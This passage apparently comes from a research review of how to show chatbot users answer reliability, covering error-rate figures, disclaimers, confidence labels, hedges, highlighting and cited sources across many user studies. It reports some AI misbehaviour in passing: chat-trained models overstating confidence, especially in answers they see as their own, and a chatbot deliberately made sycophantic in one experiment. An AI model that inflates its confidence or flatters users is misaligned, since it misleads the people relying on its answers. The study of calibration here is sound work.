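| 95% range for that rate | 12% to 18% | 22% to 30% |
| Wrong claims, out of all claims in the answers | 170 of 3,400 (5%) | 243 of 2,700 (9%) |

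*Settings: free app, default effort, version of February 3, 2027. Grading: a model with web access; pharmacists rechecked 200 answers and agreed on 184 (92%).*

Most users would need only one line of this information beside an answer, such as "About 1 in 7 answers to dose questions contained a wrong dose when the chatbot searched the web, and about 1 in 4 when it didn't." Journalists, researchers and cautious users could use the rest to check that the line is fair.

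The range affects what the user should do. At the earlier threshold of 25%, the user can skip the check when search is on, because the top of the range is 18%. With search off, the range is 22% to 30%, so the true rate could be on either side of the threshold. For a dangerous drug, where the threshold might be 5% or lower, the user should check whether search is on or off.

Narrower subjects would make the figure more relevant but less precise. If only 40 of the 680 answers concerned patients with kidney failure and 10 of those were wrong, the error rate would be 25%, with a range of roughly 13% to 40%. Halving that range would take about four times as many questions. A developer with millions of conversations to sample from could find that many for common subjects, though paying experts to check the grading would cost more.

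## Accuracy figures and general warnings tested on users

A line such as "About 1 in 7 answers to dose questions contained a wrong dose" helps only if people adjust their trust to the number. The best-known experiments on whether they do used older prediction systems that give one answer per case, such as "genuine" or "fake". People used these systems' accuracy figures poorly, even though a figure for one narrow task is easier to apply than a chatbot's would be.

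### Any figure can raise trust

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowdworkers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, some with help from a program that was right 87% of the time. Each version of the experiment had 80 workers, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every right answer. Workers without help got 51.1% right, about the same as guessing. Those who saw the program's verdict got 61.9% right, and those who also saw a line stating its 87% accuracy got 74.6% right.

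For other groups, the researchers falsely gave the accuracy as 70%, 60% or 50%, without changing the verdicts. Workers followed the program a little less as the figure fell, but even those who read "50%" followed it significantly more often than workers who saw no figure. A program with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so even a worker who is only guessing has no reason to follow it more than a program of unknown accuracy. Perhaps any figure made the program look as if someone had tested it. Workers also followed the verdicts more when the researchers highlighted random words in the reviews.

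The extra trust improved workers' answers, but only because the program's real accuracy was much higher than the false figure. If the program had really been right half the time, following it more often would not have helped them.

Explaining the figure as a frequency removed most of the effect. When Lai and Tan added that 50% accuracy "means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times", workers followed the program about 10% less, and no longer significantly more than workers who saw no figure. They tried this wording only with 50% and 60%, so it isn't clear whether "9 out of 10" would raise trust by the right amount. The wording may have helped people understand the number or only drawn attention to the errors. The result is still a modest reason to write "1 in 7 answers" instead of "15%".

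### Stated accuracy against experience

People who use a system for a while also see how often it is right, which may not match the published figure. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied the effect of this mismatch in three preregistered experiments with 3,793 people. Participants read about someone at a real speed-dating event and predicted whether that person would want to see their date again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

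In the largest experiment, some participants saw no accuracy figure, and others read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large set of earlier cases. The figures were true because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. All four made the same predictions on the 40 events participants saw.

People switched to the model's answer more often if they had read that its accuracy was 90% or 95% than if they had read 60%, 70% or no figure. Switching rates differed little between 90% and 95%, or among the other three conditions. In Lai and Tan's study, a low figure had raised trust, but here it neither raised nor lowered it noticeably. Paying participants 10 cents for each right answer made no detectable difference.

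After 20 predictions, participants saw their own accuracy and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. The stated figure explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched before this feedback and only 1.4% afterwards. In a second experiment, the model got 55% of the first 20 right, and after the feedback people who had read "90%" no longer followed it significantly more than people who had read "60%". When the model got all 20 right, the difference remained. In a third experiment, which used a wider gap of 50% versus 90%, the stated figure still had an effect even after people had seen the model do badly.

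An ideal user who accepted the stated figure would have changed their estimate much less, because the figure came from 500 cases and the feedback screen covered only 20. Someone who reads "60%" and then sees 16 right out of 20 should estimate about 61%, because (300 + 16) / 520 = 0.608. Someone who reads "90%" and sees the same feedback should stay at about 90%. However, participants didn't know how many cases the figure was based on, and they may have doubted that those cases resembled their own, a doubt that is often justified for chatbots.

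People may generalise from the wrong experience. A user who has seen a chatbot answer 20 easy questions correctly may start to ignore a published error rate for hard ones. Yin and colleagues also found signs that people compare the model's record with their own and trust it more if it did better, unless it fell far short of its stated accuracy. If so, people who know little about a subject would be the quickest to trust a mediocre model, though they also have the least to lose by following it.

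### Teaching people where a language model fails

In the closest study of subject-level information about a language model, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) taught people where GPT-3.5-turbo did badly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects. The lessons described the model's weak areas instead of giving accuracy figures, and they did not improve the answers people gave with the model's help.

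Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that this was the wrong measure, because people who doubt an answer may have no better one to give. They asked 20 people whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, taught them the same descriptions, and then asked about the questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

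The benefit varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Correct predictions before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Each row covers very few questions, so the exact percentages mean little. But Stringham and colleagues found that people had applied descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't fit, which plausibly explains the declines. These mistakes seem to have left people worse off on some subjects than they would have been with no teaching.

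This evidence is encouraging but weak. The study had no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers first tried crowdworkers, but even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six workers to have understood the task. However, participants without graduate training in computer science gained more than those with it, so ordinary users might benefit if someone could explain the information clearly.

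For subject-level disclosures to work, errors also have to cluster in areas that people can recognise. The researchers searched a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. A lower threshold would identify more weak areas in the stronger model, but warnings about each one would also steer people away from a larger share of right answers. Subject-level disclosures may therefore become less useful as models improve, unless the categories become finer.

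### Demonstrating a weakness

Developers can also show people how a system fails. In the experiment by Ventura and colleagues, 418 people in the UK rated an AI system's predictions on 15 photographs of skin lesions. With each photograph they saw a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Everyone learned the system's overall accuracy beforehand. The researchers then gave each person one of five introductions:

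- no example predictions;
- examples of confident predictions;
- examples of unconfident predictions;
- one example of each;
- one of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

The demonstration raised people's average trust in the predictions to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.67 with no examples, and raised their estimates of the system's accuracy by about 0.06. The three groups that saw only examples fell in between, and whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no detectable difference. None of the three differed significantly from the demonstration group in trust, so the rise in trust may have come from receiving more information of any kind, much as random highlighting raised trust in the hotel-review experiment.

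It isn't clear that the higher trust was better calibrated. The researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of the system's performance. The gap between trust and performance differed significantly between the demonstration group and the no-example group on only three measures, and the gap between estimated accuracy and performance did so on four.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, compared with 3% for the introduction. Some of that 31% probably comes from how the gap is calculated. If two people both report trust of 0.7, but one saw a set with 60% accuracy and the other a set with 80%, the first appears to trust too much and the second too little, even though the set had no effect on their trust. The cases explained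 only about 6% of the variation in trust itself, and the introduction about 5%. People did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but nobody told them which predictions were right. Students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also failed to learn without feedback.

Demonstrating a model's weakness might still show people which cases to doubt, which an accuracy figure can't do. Someone who has seen a slight blur change the model's prediction has a reason to doubt its predictions for blurred photographs in particular. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be to show how much its answers differ when someone asks the same dosing question several times. Users could then repeat their own question to see whether the answer changes.

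The skin-lesion experiment would have missed this benefit because it compared average ratings between groups. If a demonstration makes people trust the model more on sharp photographs and less on blurred ones, their average trust could rise even as they get better at judging when to trust it. A better test would include both kinds of photograph and compare trust in the model on each.

### A disclaimer compared with two alternatives

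General warnings of the "can make mistakes" kind might at least make people think again before accepting a claim. Bo and colleagues tested this with 400 people. Each answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered before and after seeing advice written by GPT-4o, which came in one of four forms:

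- the advice alone;
- the advice with a disclaimer at the end, which began "Remember to verify this information" and explained that the model might not know the user's full context;
- the advice with red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability;
- an argument or calculation that stopped short of giving the answer, so that people had to work it out.

The table counts only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, a person counts as accepting the advice if they moved more than halfway toward the model's number, and advice counts as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's first estimate.

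| | LSAT: bad advice accepted (overreliance) | LSAT: good advice rejected (underreliance) | Jars: bad advice accepted (overreliance) | Jars: good advice rejected (underreliance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Answer left out | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

Highlighting made people more cautious about bad advice on the LSAT questions, as did leaving out the answer, but both also seem to have made people reject more good advice. Only the disclaimer reduced both the acceptance of bad advice and the rejection of good advice. People accepted good advice 1.17 times as often as bad advice when they saw the advice alone, and 1.62 times as often when they also saw the disclaimer.

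That improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the evidence for it is weak, because Bo and colleagues report 36 comparisons with the advice-only group, and one or two would be expected to pass the usual threshold by chance. The disclaimer had no clear benefit with the jars.

The results also depend on the roughly equal mix of good and bad advice. Suppose the model's answer had been the better one in 90% of disagreements, and people had accepted good and bad advice at the same rates as before. On the LSAT questions, they would have made the right decision 64% of the time with the advice alone, 70% with the disclaimer, 59% with the answer left out and 53% with highlighting. With the jars, the disclaimer would have lowered the figure from 76% to 71%.

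Across all the LSAT groups, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. The disclaimer helped somewhat here too, because people who saw it and followed the advice gained less confidence when the advice was bad than when it was good.

### A disclaimer in the classroom

Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested a similar warning in a real course in spring 2024 (*Disclosures & Disclaimers*). In their experiment, 199 computer science students at a Canadian university each answered a question about databases and could then revise the answer with help from a tutor built on GPT-4. For some students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check it, which the model wrote anew each time.

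The tutor gave poor advice on this question. Students' average score fell by 0.10 out of 1 after they used it, while their confidence rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale. Scores fell by 0.05 among students who saw the disclaimer and by 0.14 among those who didn't. This suggests that the disclaimer reduced overreliance, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Students who saw the disclaimer also made slightly fewer changes to their answers (1.04 against 1.26), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

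They did write longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22, perhaps to give it more context or question it more closely. They didn't rate their trust in it any lower. Because the tutor's advice was mostly bad, the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer would also have led students to reject good advice.

Some students had also read a description of what the tutor would and wouldn't do, either a short summary or its full hidden instructions. As in the skin-lesion experiment, describing the system's limits made people think better of it. These students expected the tutor to be more helpful, and their ratings then fell further once they had used it.

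When the researchers asked students what else they would have liked to know, many wanted accuracy statistics, a percentage for each answer, or citations to the course material. Some wanted the instructor to guarantee the tutor's answers so that students wouldn't be responsible for its mistakes.

### Why results on warnings conflict

Warnings have fared less well in other experiments. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues, 186 fourth-year medical students chose between two diagnoses for each of three patients, then read arguments for the other one, presented as advice from ChatGPT. Some of the students also saw ChatGPT's own warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", but it did not have the intended effect.

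A more specific warning can also fail. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed a real personal dispute with a chatbot that researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Some people saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot tended to side with users, and others saw a banner that also described the harm this could do. The banners changed people's opinion of the chatbot but had little effect on how right they felt they were in the dispute or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

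| Task | Warning | Could users check the advice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT logic questions | Fixed sentence at the end of the advice | Yes, by rereading the question | Less overreliance and no more underreliance |
| Beans in jars | The same sentence | Hardly, since many beans were out of sight | No clear benefit |
| Database question | Reminder in each reply, in varying words | Probably, against course material | Smaller fall in scores (p = 0.06) |
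| Ambiguous diagnoses | ChatGPT's standard warning | No, because each case fitted both diagnoses | Warning failed |
| Personal disputes | Banner above the chat | Not within the experiment | Opinions changed, influence didn't |

Some of the conflict may be due to chance. If the true effect in the classroom was as large as the measured effect, an experiment of that size would produce a statistically significant result a little less than half the time. Two such experiments could easily appear to disagree even if the disclaimer worked equally well in both.

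Whether people could check the answer best explains the differences in the table. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, but an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a person who heeds the disclaimer can go through the argument again. A person estimating the number of beans in a jar from a photograph can't check this way, because the beans in the middle are hidden. The health-advice experiment by Liao and Sundar also supports this explanation, since trust in the false advice fell only among people who checked it.

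Timing may matter too. In both experiments with promising results, the warning came at the end of the advice, when people were about to decide whether to use it. Jones and colleagues gave their warning, which proved no substitute for feedback, before the conversations began. But timing can't explain why the same sentence in the same position seemed to help with logic questions and not with jars.

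Respondents to the survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) gave low marks to phrases such as "AI can make mistakes", which most of them already knew, and preferred direct suggestions such as "double-check for accuracy". But the wording people prefer may not change what they do. In the experiment on personal disputes, a warning changed what people said about a chatbot but not how they acted. ChatGPT's standard warning also includes an instruction to check "important info", but it doesn't specify what to check or how. A note beside a medicine's dose could instead direct users to its leaflet.

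None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how a warning's effect changes with repetition. Participants in the LSAT and jar experiment saw the disclaimer four times, while a regular ChatGPT user may see the standard warning hundreds of times a year. Bo and colleagues raise the problem of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unnecessary. Alarm fatigue should get worse as models improve. If 2% of answers are wrong, a warning on every answer is unnecessary 98% of the time. The medical students had probably seen ChatGPT's warning many times before the trial, which might be one reason the warning failed. Varying the words, as the classroom tutor did, or showing the warning only on riskier questions might slow alarm fatigue.

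A direct test would use factual questions and a model that is usually right. Researchers would randomly assign who sees a warning and, separately, who can open a reliable source, and measure both overreliance and underreliance. If people's ability to check answers explains the results so far, the warning should reduce overreliance mainly among people who have the source. It should also do those people little harm when the model is right, because checking would confirm the answer.

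## Confidence shown beside individual answers

ChatGPT shows the same warning under every answer, so the warning doesn't help users choose which answers to check. A confidence indicator could help, but its value depends on how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones and on how users respond to it.

### Where the score comes from

Software can estimate the chance that a chatbot's answer is right from the probability the model gives to each token as it writes. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in each word, converted the average back to a probability, and subtracted it from 1 to get an uncertainty score. This takes almost no extra computation, but a low probability may reflect a choice of wording rather than doubt about the fact. For example, a model asked for the capital of Kiribati might always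 name the same place but split its probability between "Tarawa" and "South Tarawa". A variant called P(True) reduces this problem. The software shows the model its proposed answer, prompts it to label the answer true or false, and reads off the probability of "true".

Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and group its answers by meaning. If 17 of 20 answers name the same place, agreement is 85%. This method takes far more computing, and a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time.

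The easiest way to get a confidence rating is to ask the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high". This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the rating in the same way as the rest of its text.

Finally, a separate program can compare each claim with a source. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) describes "factuality scores" that measure how well a claim matches a document the user can assume is correct. A true claim may score badly if the document doesn't mention it, and the program can make mistakes, as the models that grade accuracy tests do.

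### How accurate the scores are

Turning a language model into a chatbot makes its probabilities less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice questions. The expected calibration error of the models' probabilities averaged 0.06 before chat training and 0.22 after it, when questions were in the usual chat format, although the models got slightly more questions right. One proposed reason is that the reward systems used in training favour confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

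The researchers also asked the models directly how confident they were. They placed the same answer in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's, and the models reported more confidence in answers that appeared to be their own.

| Method | Average calibration error after chat training | Extra confidence in the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer option | 0.22 | not tested |
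| P(True) | 0.29 | 16 points |
| Stated percentage | 0.61 | 18 points |
| Stated phrase | 0.50 | 27 points |

The models had to rate all four options for each question, three of them wrong, so the errors are probably larger than they would be for answers a model chose. The comparison between the two positions is more useful because it suggests a correction that requires no retraining, which is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it and then ask for a confidence score. This lowered the average calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method.

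These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the largest has 70 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. But Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 showed that overconfidence persists.

Better calibration would still leave the problem of discrimination, which is telling right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) collects published results and finds that confidence scores on realistic factual questions usually have an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. A method based on agreement among repeated answers averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, so a right answer scored higher than a wrong one in about four out of five pairs. For GPT-4o-mini, the AUC was only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies, which contain many obscure facts. These results come from older models.

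### Putting confidence into words

A model's internal probabilities are a much better guide to which of its answers are correct than the judgments of people who read its ordinary explanations. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, 301 people each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o-mini. The models' probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. The 122 people who saw standard explanations had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance (0.5).

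The other 179 participants saw explanations that expressed high, medium or low confidence, beginning with phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". The explanations came in three lengths. Stronger wording and longer explanations both made people more confident in the answer, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers balanced the wordings across questions, so "I am sure" often accompanied an answer to which the model gave a low probability. A UC Irvine news release (2025) describes the wording as linked to the model's internal confidence, but the researchers simulated that link afterwards, by keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In that subset, people's calibration and discrimination were both better than with standard explanations.

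This is good evidence that people can use such phrases, but the benefit might be smaller in practice. The researchers chose questions that covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly. A chatbot that is highly confident in nearly every answer would have few to mark as doubtful.

The wording may matter too. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any other resources. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot. Half of these answers were wrong. For two of the groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

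| | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Final answer was correct | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |

Only the first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and improved accuracy compared with no hedges. But the two versions didn't differ significantly on either measure, so this is weak evidence that first-person wording works better. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again.

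The hedges appeared on right and wrong answers alike, so they couldn't have shown people which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked by making people more cautious and more likely to check answers. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged answers.

Hedges help users more when half of an AI's answers are wrong than when few are, so a mostly accurate chatbot has to hedge selectively. First-person hedges raised the share of questions people answered correctly from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 95% to 83% when the AI was right. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, first-person hedges on every answer would have lowered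 overall accuracy from 87% to 85%, and impersonal ones from 89% to 80%.

A model can't simply translate its hedges into another language, because the same wording may be less reliable there. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models answer 7,494 questions in each of five languages and include a phrase expressing their confidence in each answer. When GPT-4o used strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% to 18% in French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. When the larger of two Llama 3.1 models used strong wording, it was wrong 36% of the time in English and 66% in German. Both models were less accurate overall outside English, which explains part of the difference.

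The researchers then recruited three groups of 45 people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw a difficult geography question and only the start of an answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. Japanese speakers also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is more common in everyday Japanese and so signals less doubt. GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese, but readers gave those hedges less weight.

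Rathi and colleagues multiply the reliance and error rates to estimate that a strongly worded GPT-4o answer has a 12% chance of misleading a reader in Japanese and a 7% chance in English. The model used strong wording less often in Japanese, which the calculation doesn't include, so the estimate doesn't show that Japanese users are misled more often overall.

### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

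A single score for a long answer doesn't show which sentence to doubt. Do and colleagues tested colour-coding parts of an answer by score in two experiments with 208 IBM employees, who read the answer beside a source text. Participants first saw the plain answer, then versions with colours on every phrase or word, colours only on low-scoring parts, or the scores themselves. They liked colours on every phrase best. In the second experiment, this version raised average trust in the AI system from 2.75 to 3.67 on a seven-point scale.

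The answers were deliberately full of errors and their text never changed, so it isn't obvious that people should have trusted the system more. They may have given it credit for flagging its own mistakes. People who had initially rated the answer as inaccurate gained trust after seeing the colours, while the few who had rated it as accurate lost some. Do and colleagues suggest the colours calibrated trust in both directions, but people who start with unusually high or low ratings tend to move toward the average anyway. The experiments also didn't test whether anyone got better at recognising false phrases.

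In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared highlighting doubtful text with hiding it. They gave 148 employees of their company AI-written biographies in which an average of 43% of the facts were wrong. Participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open a Wikipedia page to check.

| Version of the biography | Statements judged correctly | Opened the Wikipedia page | Belief that the AI was trustworthy (out of 5) |
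|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| False parts highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| False parts removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

People who saw the false parts highlighted did significantly worse than those who saw them removed or made vague, though none of the four versions differed significantly from the plain text. They may have done worse because they checked less, but the difference in how often they opened pages could be due to chance.

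Hiding text worked well partly because detection was nearly perfect. Human annotators had labelled every fact, and the researchers corrected the vague versions by hand. Software with an AUC of 0.8 would hide many true facts and leave some false ones visible. Readers might then trust the remaining errors more, because the doubtful parts would seem to be gone.

Villavicencio and colleagues at the University of Minnesota used confidence scores from a real model. Their 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was right on four of them. One group saw no scores. Another saw a percentage for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning, and the last saw words shaded in red according to their token probabilities.

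| Score shown for | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the scores improved accuracy. Word-level shading made people agree with the model more often (73% overall, against 67% without scores), both when it was right and when it was wrong. In Bo and colleagues' study, by contrast, highlighting made people follow both good and bad advice less.

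The diagram of reasoning steps led people to check answers less. They opened a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and they searched the web less. They may have felt that examining the diagram was a form of checking. The three displays differed in both their method of estimating confidence and their level of detail, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the differences in checking.

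### Labels tested on 5,151 people

The largest of these studies combines interviews, a survey and an experiment. In March 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. They showed them designs that included an answer about a medicine's side effects labelled "85%". All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood confidence in incompatible ways:

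- the chance that the answer is right;
- the share of the answer that is accurate;
- the share that comes from the cited source;
- a sign that the system has already checked the answer.

Several people switched between these meanings during a single interview. An answer with 20 claims contains three errors if 85% of its claims are accurate, but probably none if 85% is the chance that the whole answer is right. Someone who thinks the system has already checked the answer may not check any of it. Interviews with eight young people can't establish how common each reading is, but they do show that a percentage without an explanation is easy to misunderstand.

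The interviewees valued sources as evidence they could inspect for themselves. They said that checking sources took effort and that some links led to pages that didn't exist. They preferred short excerpts that showed which part of the source supported a claim.

In May 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. For health questions, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes. Nearly 95% checked answers some of the time, while 39 people never did and 14 always did. Those who checked mostly searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot provided. Asking for a confidence rating was among the least common methods. Only 10% thought chatbots gave them "very much" of the information they needed to judge an answer.

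In the June 2025 experiment, each of 5,151 people saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or badly wrong. One wrong answer recommended a starting dose of 500 mg of labetalol instead of 100 mg. Some people saw no indicator or only source icons. The rest saw a high or low confidence level, shown as a small label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence accompanied by source icons.

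People rated answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and answers marked as low confidence at 3.62. Both ratings are for labelled answers, so neither is a baseline. Correct answers also scored 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the label affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. Both effects were very small. A difference of 0.15 is about 4% of the scale's range, even though the two confidence percentages in the experiment were 55 points apart.

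Warren and colleagues assigned the labels independently of whether the answer was right, so their experiment measures how people respond to labels but can't show whether labels improve calibration. The effects of the label and of correctness didn't interact significantly, so adding them gives a rough estimate of what perfect labels would do. If every right answer had a high-confidence label and every wrong one a low-confidence label, the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers would double from about 0.15 to about 0.3 points, a small improvement in how well people tell them apart.

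The indicator's format made little difference. After correction for multiple comparisons, perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between any two formats, or between any format and no indicator. Most interviewees had preferred percentages to labels, yet people who saw percentages trusted the chatbot least. Source icons and simple labels produced the highest trust, and people rated source icons with a sentence about confidence highest for giving them enough information to judge the answer. The icons were only pictures, so these results don't show what happens when people read the sources.

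Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the kind of indicator no longer significantly affected trust. Trust fell more after high-confidence labels than after low-confidence ones, which suggests that a confident error reduces trust in a chatbot more than a cautious one. Warren and colleagues also suggest that indicators have less effect on medical questions, but the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy didn't differ significantly by topic.

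A static screenshot may have made the labels seem less important than they would in real use. Participants couldn't click on anything and had no decision to make. They also saw only one answer, so they couldn't learn from experience whether the labels were reliable.

### When right and wrong answers have the same score

If 100 answers carry a perfectly calibrated "85%", 15 of them are wrong, and the user can't tell from the label which ones. The score therefore seems useless to someone who knows nothing else about the subject. Steyvers and colleagues found that people kept the model's answer 82% of the time on multiple-choice questions. When they changed it, their new answer was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they rejected.

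A model that tries to avoid errors by declining to answer may also withhold many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and whose confidence scores have an AUC of 0.71. To reduce errors to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even with an AUC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28%.

But a user can check a doubtful answer instead of discarding it, and the check reveals whether it is wrong. Suppose the simulated model gives 1,000 answers, 250 of them wrong, and flags those it would have withheld, 200 wrong and 390 right. With the earlier losses of 1 for a check and 4 for a missed error, checking all 590 flagged answers and accepting the rest gives a total loss of 590 + 50 × 4 = 790. Checking everything or checking nothing would give a loss of 1,000. With an AUC of 0.85, the user would check only 410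 answers, and the total loss would fall to 610.

This saving depends on the stakes. In the first case, about 12% of the unflagged answers are still wrong. If missing an error is 20 times as bad as having to check an answer, any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong is worth checking. The user should then check every answer, so the score saves no work.

Some evidence suggests that people use displayed confidence to decide how much to check an answer. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said it would help decide "how much research I should put in myself", and participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment searched more after first-person hedges. In the Minnesota experiment, people who saw scores for each reasoning step searched the web for 16% of questions when the model was right and 34% when it was wrong. Those who saw one score for the whole answer also reported more searching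 when the model was wrong. People who saw no scores, or only word-level shading, showed no significant difference.

Participants targeted their checks better but still didn't get more answers right, probably in part because the questions were hard to check. Villavicencio and colleagues chose questions that popular search engines couldn't readily answer, and one participant who reported verifying carefully got only half of them right. A score would be more useful for a question that users can settle in a minute by reading a medicine's leaflet. A label could avoid the confusion over "85%" by giving the error rate and an action, such as "About 1 in 3 answers with this label is wrong. Check the leaflet."

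Even a reliable score misses errors that the model makes with high confidence. Yona and colleagues propose that a chatbot's wording should reflect how consistently the model would give the same answer if asked again. Matching wording to consistency is easier than determining whether the answer is true, and it would expose many guesses. But a model that has learned the wrong drug dose from an outdated page may give it every time with high confidence, and only evidence from outside the model can reveal that kind of mistake.

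## Sources, citations and training-data tracing

Outside evidence can expose a model's confident mistakes, and links to sources are the usual way to provide it. "Provenance" can refer to pages the software fetched before the model answered, citations attached to the answer, or training documents that contain the same words as the answer.

### Pages fetched before the answer

A chatbot that searches the web writes its own queries and cites only some of the pages it receives. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When they searched, ChatGPT received an average of 43 web addresses per user message and DeepSeek received 14. ChatGPT cited about 13% of the addresses it received, and Grok cited 2%.

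A list of fetched pages shows what text the model had available, but the model may have ignored a page, misread it or answered from its training. Searching also doesn't guarantee a better answer. Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to models from different companies and compared each model's answers when it chose to search with its answers when it couldn't. Searching raised GPT-5.3-chat's average factuality score from 2.8 to 3.5 out of 5, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 3.4 to 3.3.

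The models also differed greatly in how often they searched. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of the 1,000 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. *Sources of Truth* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini searched on only half of 380 requests about mental health. Its other answers averaged more than 1,300 characters but had no citations. An answer without sources may have come entirely from training, in which case the model's knowledge cutoff applies to all of it.

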